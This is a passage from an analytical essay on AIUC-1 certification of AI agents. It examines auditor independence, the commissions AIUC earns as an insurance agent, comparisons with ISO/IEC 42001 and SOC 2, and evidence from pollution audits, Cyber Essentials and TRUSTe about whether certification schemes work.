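3. A vendor that fails is less likely to return, so AIUC and the auditor both gain from a pass.
4. The standard leaves a lot to judgement, so a lenient assessor can pass a weak agent without breaking a rule.
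5. No outside body supervises the auditors' AIUC-1 work or AIUC's tests.
6. Therefore, weak agents may get certificates, and buyers would struggle to tell.

Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job-seekers, describes AIUC's business model as selling assurance and insurance together. The July 2026 text of AIUC's standard sets no pass mark and lets the vendor grade the severity of its own risks.

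The third premise is stronger for the auditors than for AIUC. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. But AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate, so a vendor that dislikes its results can't take the agent to a more lenient tester. AIUC has also given up one of its roles, because outside firms now assess the controls. When AIUC launched, Reinsurance News quoted it describing its own tests as "audits".

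AIUC itself warned in its reply to the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". AIUC is the single tester, so if its tests missed a kind of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it.

The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating industry, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is particularly apt for AIUC, which modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

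Credit ratings from the 1970s show that it matters who pays the assessor. Early in that decade, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, after which its ratings rose to match. The rise occurred among bonds for which Standard & Poor's could expect larger fees or had a stronger conflict of interest. Both agencies had long-standing reputations to protect, so AIUC's wish to protect its own reputation does little to resolve the concern about who pays.

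### Whether insurance makes AIUC strict

AIUC's founders have a better answer, which is that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. An ordinary auditor keeps its fee if a client's agent fails the following month, but an insurer has to pay the claim. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way to align incentives, between top-down regulation and companies' voluntary commitments.

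However, AIUC does not pay the claims. According to Mindgard, it is a managing general agent rather than a licensed insurer, so it designs and prices policies on behalf of an insurance company. Beazley has been named as one such insurer. The insurer issues the policy and is liable for claims, while AIUC earns a commission on the premium. AIUC may also earn a "contingent" commission, a bonus that depends on how the insurer's whole group of policies performs.

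AIUC has not published its fees or commission rates, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the vendor pays AIUC $50,000 a year for certification and pays the insurer a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC receives 15%. Suppose also that AIUC has 40 insured clients and earns a $5,000 bonus on each in a good year, but a single $2 million claim would eliminate all the bonuses.

- AIUC's income from the agent, before costs: $50,000 + $15,000 = $65,000
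- AIUC's loss from a $2 million claim: 40 × $5,000 = $200,000
- The insurer's income from the agent: $100,000 − $15,000 = $85,000
- The insurer's loss from the claim: $2,000,000

On these figures, AIUC would profit from certifying the agent unless the chance of the claim was above about 33% (65,000 ÷ 200,000). The insurer would want to refuse it if the chance was above about 4% (85,000 ÷ 2,000,000). So AIUC has a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than the insurer, which pays the claim.

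This leaves out the penalty AIUC probably fears most, which is that Beazley could stop backing its policies if the claims were bad enough. AIUC would then lose the commission on all of them. But *Why You Should Join* says the bonus can depend on the volume of business as well as on losses, which rewards AIUC for insuring more agents. AIUC's investors will also expect it to grow. It has raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*.

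The insurer is therefore the real check. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar point about proposals for private bodies to certify the most advanced AI models, in which developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. LawAI would rather make liability insurance mandatory, because insurers would risk their own capital on their judgements. AIUC's partner does risk its own capital, but it may rely on AIUC's tests to decide what to insure. Its involvement would be more reassuring if it also tested a few certified agents itself.

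### What the policies cover

The insurance argument also applies only to insured agents. A vendor can be certified without buying a policy, in which case AIUC's commission doesn't depend on how the vendor's agent behaves.

An insurer has a stake in the losses its policy covers. TBPN Digest lists financial losses from invented answers and data leaks under ElevenLabs' policy, the first of its kind. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Why You Should Join describes AIUC's policies in general, which have limits of up to $50 million, and adds brand damage, intellectual property infringement, and tool failures such as incorrect refunds. A buyer who wants protection against incorrect refunds should check that the vendor's policy covers tool failures.

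These descriptions include much less about exclusions. They also don't give the size of the retention, the part of each loss that the vendor pays itself. Any sensible retention would be far above the $42 the agent sent to Mr Lind, so the insurer would have no direct reason to prevent mistakes like that one, however many customers they annoyed. It has even less reason to care about an agent that wrongly refuses refunds, unless the customers sue.

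Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because a dangerous agent will be expensive or impossible to insure. The premium would be a useful signal if buyers could see it. An insurer can cover a risky agent by charging more or excluding the risk, and the vendor would still display the same certificate as other vendors. The purchasing manager should therefore ask for the policy and the premium per million dollars of insurance.

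She might also find out what the vendor paid AIUC for certification. Mindgard says there is no list price and that the cost varies with the deployment, the auditor and the repairs needed. Nobody has published typical premiums either, so outsiders can't tell whether AIUC earns more from certifying agents or from insuring them. If certification brings in most of its money, the insurance argument is weak.

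Demand for this kind of cover is likely to grow because ordinary policies are narrowing. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to ISO/IEC 42001), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to help an AI insurance market develop.

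Vendors have alternatives to AIUC. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a policy launched in November. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes a company that, like AIUC, assesses AI systems and sells insurance that others underwrite, in Armilla's case at Lloyd's of London. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026).

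Competition among insurers could help settle whether AIUC-1 works. If an insurer with no link to AIUC offered a substantial discount for certified agents, it would be betting its own money that they fail less often.

### How other schemes police their assessors

A refund agent's vendor pays the assessor in all three of the main certification schemes it might use, but under AIUC-1 a single company holds far more of the other roles.

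| Role | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AIUC | ISO and IEC | AICPA |
| Approves assessors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies | State licensing boards |
| Does the assessment | Audit firm and AIUC | Certification body | Licensed accounting firm |
| Issues the result | AIUC | Certification body | Licensed accounting firm |
| Arranges linked insurance | AIUC | Nobody | Nobody |
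| Pays the assessor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |

Accredited certifiers of ISO management systems must follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems and requires the certification decision to be made by somebody who didn't take part in the audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI. An accreditation body checks the certifier's files and watches some of its audits.

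Sensiba holds accreditations for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. Its AIUC-1 accreditation comes from AIUC, while its ISO accreditation comes from ANAB, an American accreditation body that neither wrote the ISO standard nor sells insurance based on it. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is also new. ANAB granted its first in September 2024 and Sensiba's in May 2025, both before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

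Accredited ISO certifiers still have a conflict of interest, because the companies they certify pay them and shop around. But a certifier that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation, and the accreditation body earns nothing from the certificates. AIUC could get much of this benefit by asking an outside accreditation body to supervise its auditors and its own testing. It could also publish its rules on whether a firm can help a vendor prepare and then audit that vendor.

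SOC 2 relies on the rules of the accounting profession. Only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports. They must be independent of the client and must have another firm review a sample of their work every three years, and they can't charge a fee that depends on the outcome. An accountant who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

Some assurance reports may be worth very little. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower alleged that Delve, a start-up selling compliance software, had supplied customers with fabricated evidence and drafted auditors' conclusions. The allegations drew on hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports with nearly identical text. Delve denied the allegations and said that independent auditors were responsible for the final reports. Similar wording alone proves little, since many small software companies use the same cloud services and templates, but identical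 test results at hundreds of companies would be much harder to explain.

The Delve allegations show how automation could weaken an audit, including one for an agent certificate, without any change to the standard. If a vendor's software collects the evidence, fills in the report and recommends the auditor, the vendor has a commercial reason to avoid auditors who ask difficult questions.

### What the AICPA's changes would fix

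In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, which is subject to these professional rules. Desai, whose firm sells both services, calls the offering promising but warns that better methods don't guarantee credible results if the assessors aren't independent.

An accountant who signs the SOC 2 report could lose a licence over it, which is an improvement on a certificate backed only by AIUC's reputation. But the accountant's duties cover only the accountant's own work, so they don't make AIUC independent when it attacks the agent or decides whether to issue the certificate. The AICPA also now has a stake in the success of AIUC-1, because the offering carries the AICPA's name. Bramwell reports that the partners call the review "independent", which is accurate for the accountant's work but overstates AIUC's independence.

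The AICPA's proposed revision of SOC 2 would affect more companies. It would add points on AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation, poisoned data and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors could adopt them early. A separate proposal concerns how a company describes the system the report covers (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

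For the refund agent, an auditor using the new criteria would have reason to ask how the vendor prevents prompt injection. But the additions are "points of focus", which SOC 2 treats as matters to consider rather than separate requirements, so an auditor could read about the vendor's filters without anyone testing them by attacking the agent. The vendor would also still choose and pay the auditor.

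### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether an assessor's independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's regulator required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, just as an AI agent's vendor chooses and pays its assessor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

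- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining factories carried on as before. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from their chimneys, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

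Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't fully explain the improvement. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less.

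This is strong evidence that paying assessors differently can change both what they report and what the companies they assess do. Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the study doesn't show which of them caused the effect. The false reports in Gujarat were also unusually blatant, and American audit firms have more to lose in court, so the result doesn't imply that half of all certified agents should have failed.

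AIUC could copy most of the design. It already decides which firms can audit against AIUC-1, so it could assign them to vendors at random and pay them from a common pool. Repeat checks would be harder for agents than for chimneys, since two honest testers may try different attacks and get different results. But a second laboratory could rerun a sample of AIUC's tests on the same version of the agent, regrade the transcripts, and try some new attacks. Buyers would want to know if it found critical failures that AIUC had not reported.

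### Whether certified organisations suffer less harm

An honest assessment can still be useless if the standard requires the wrong things. Agent certificates are too new for there to be good evidence on whether they work, so the closest evidence comes from certification in computer security and online privacy.

The British government has backed Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security, since 2014. It covers five kinds of control, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) examined 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet with common tools. It checked these against the networks of real small businesses and found that the controls would fully or partly block nearly all the attacks. This is good evidence that the controls work when companies install them properly, but it isn't evidence that certified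 companies install them properly.

The government also says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The certificate probably explains only part of this difference. A company that volunteers for a security certificate is likely to be careful already, and it may have fewer claims because its staff also make backups and notice suspicious emails. Small certified companies can also get free cyber insurance with the certificate, and some may not claim because they forget they have it. Researchers could separate these effects by studying companies that became certified only because a government contract required it.

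Selection can also work the other way. In a 2011 study, Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a TRUSTe privacy seal. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, for example because they sent spam or distributed unwanted software. He argued that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. Sites with a seal from the stricter Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average.

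TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checks it advertised. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said the company had skipped its promised annual review more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. AIUC promises quarterly retests, so it is worth asking for their dates.

The TRUSTe results are a warning for agent certification. A vendor whose refund agent has a bad reputation may want a certificate more than a vendor whose customers already trust it. Whether the first vendor gets one depends on how many weak agents fail the tests. AIUC could publish how many applicants fail, how many pass only after repairs, and how many withdraw.

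### The early trial by Kim and colleagues

Researchers have only begun to test assurance processes for AI. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. In their own process, an assessor interviews everyone from executives to users, collects data and documents, and grades each stage of a system's development from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

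They tried it on two systems, neither of them an agent. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also asked six experts for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

The interviews revealed two problems that an adversarial test would probably have missed. The company had built the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and a designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received the tool badly in testing, and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user had no way to get concrete information on how the model affected people. These findings are a good argument for examining the process as well as the product.

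But the trial doesn't show that assurance makes AI systems better. The researchers looked at both systems retrospectively, and the company had already shut one of them down. They used interviews about the document tool to help design the grading scheme and then used the scheme to grade that tool, so the scheme's fit is unsurprising. They didn't collect the systems' data or performance records, although a main aim of the framework was to examine outcomes alongside process. No one from the communities affected by the housing system took part. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which could benefit from a market for AI assurance, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work.

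One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. AIUC-1 has found willing companies, presumably because it gives them something to show customers. Kim and colleagues also warn that organisations may use assurance merely to look responsible ("performative compliance"), and they suggest publishing the reports periodically.

### No public record of incidents or claims

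Nobody has published incident rates or insurance claims for AIUC-1-certified agents, so there is no direct evidence on whether they cause less harm than other agents.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents would need a large sample. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also face the same selection problem as with Cyber Essentials.

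With fewer agents, AIUC and its insurance partners could compare certified agents with one another and check whether those that failed more tests before certification, or needed more repairs, went on to have more claims. On the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, two AIUC representatives discussed why historical loss data no longer works for AI. If they are right, insurers have to rely on tests to set their prices. If test results didn't predict claims at all, insurers and purchasing managers would have little reason to trust those results.
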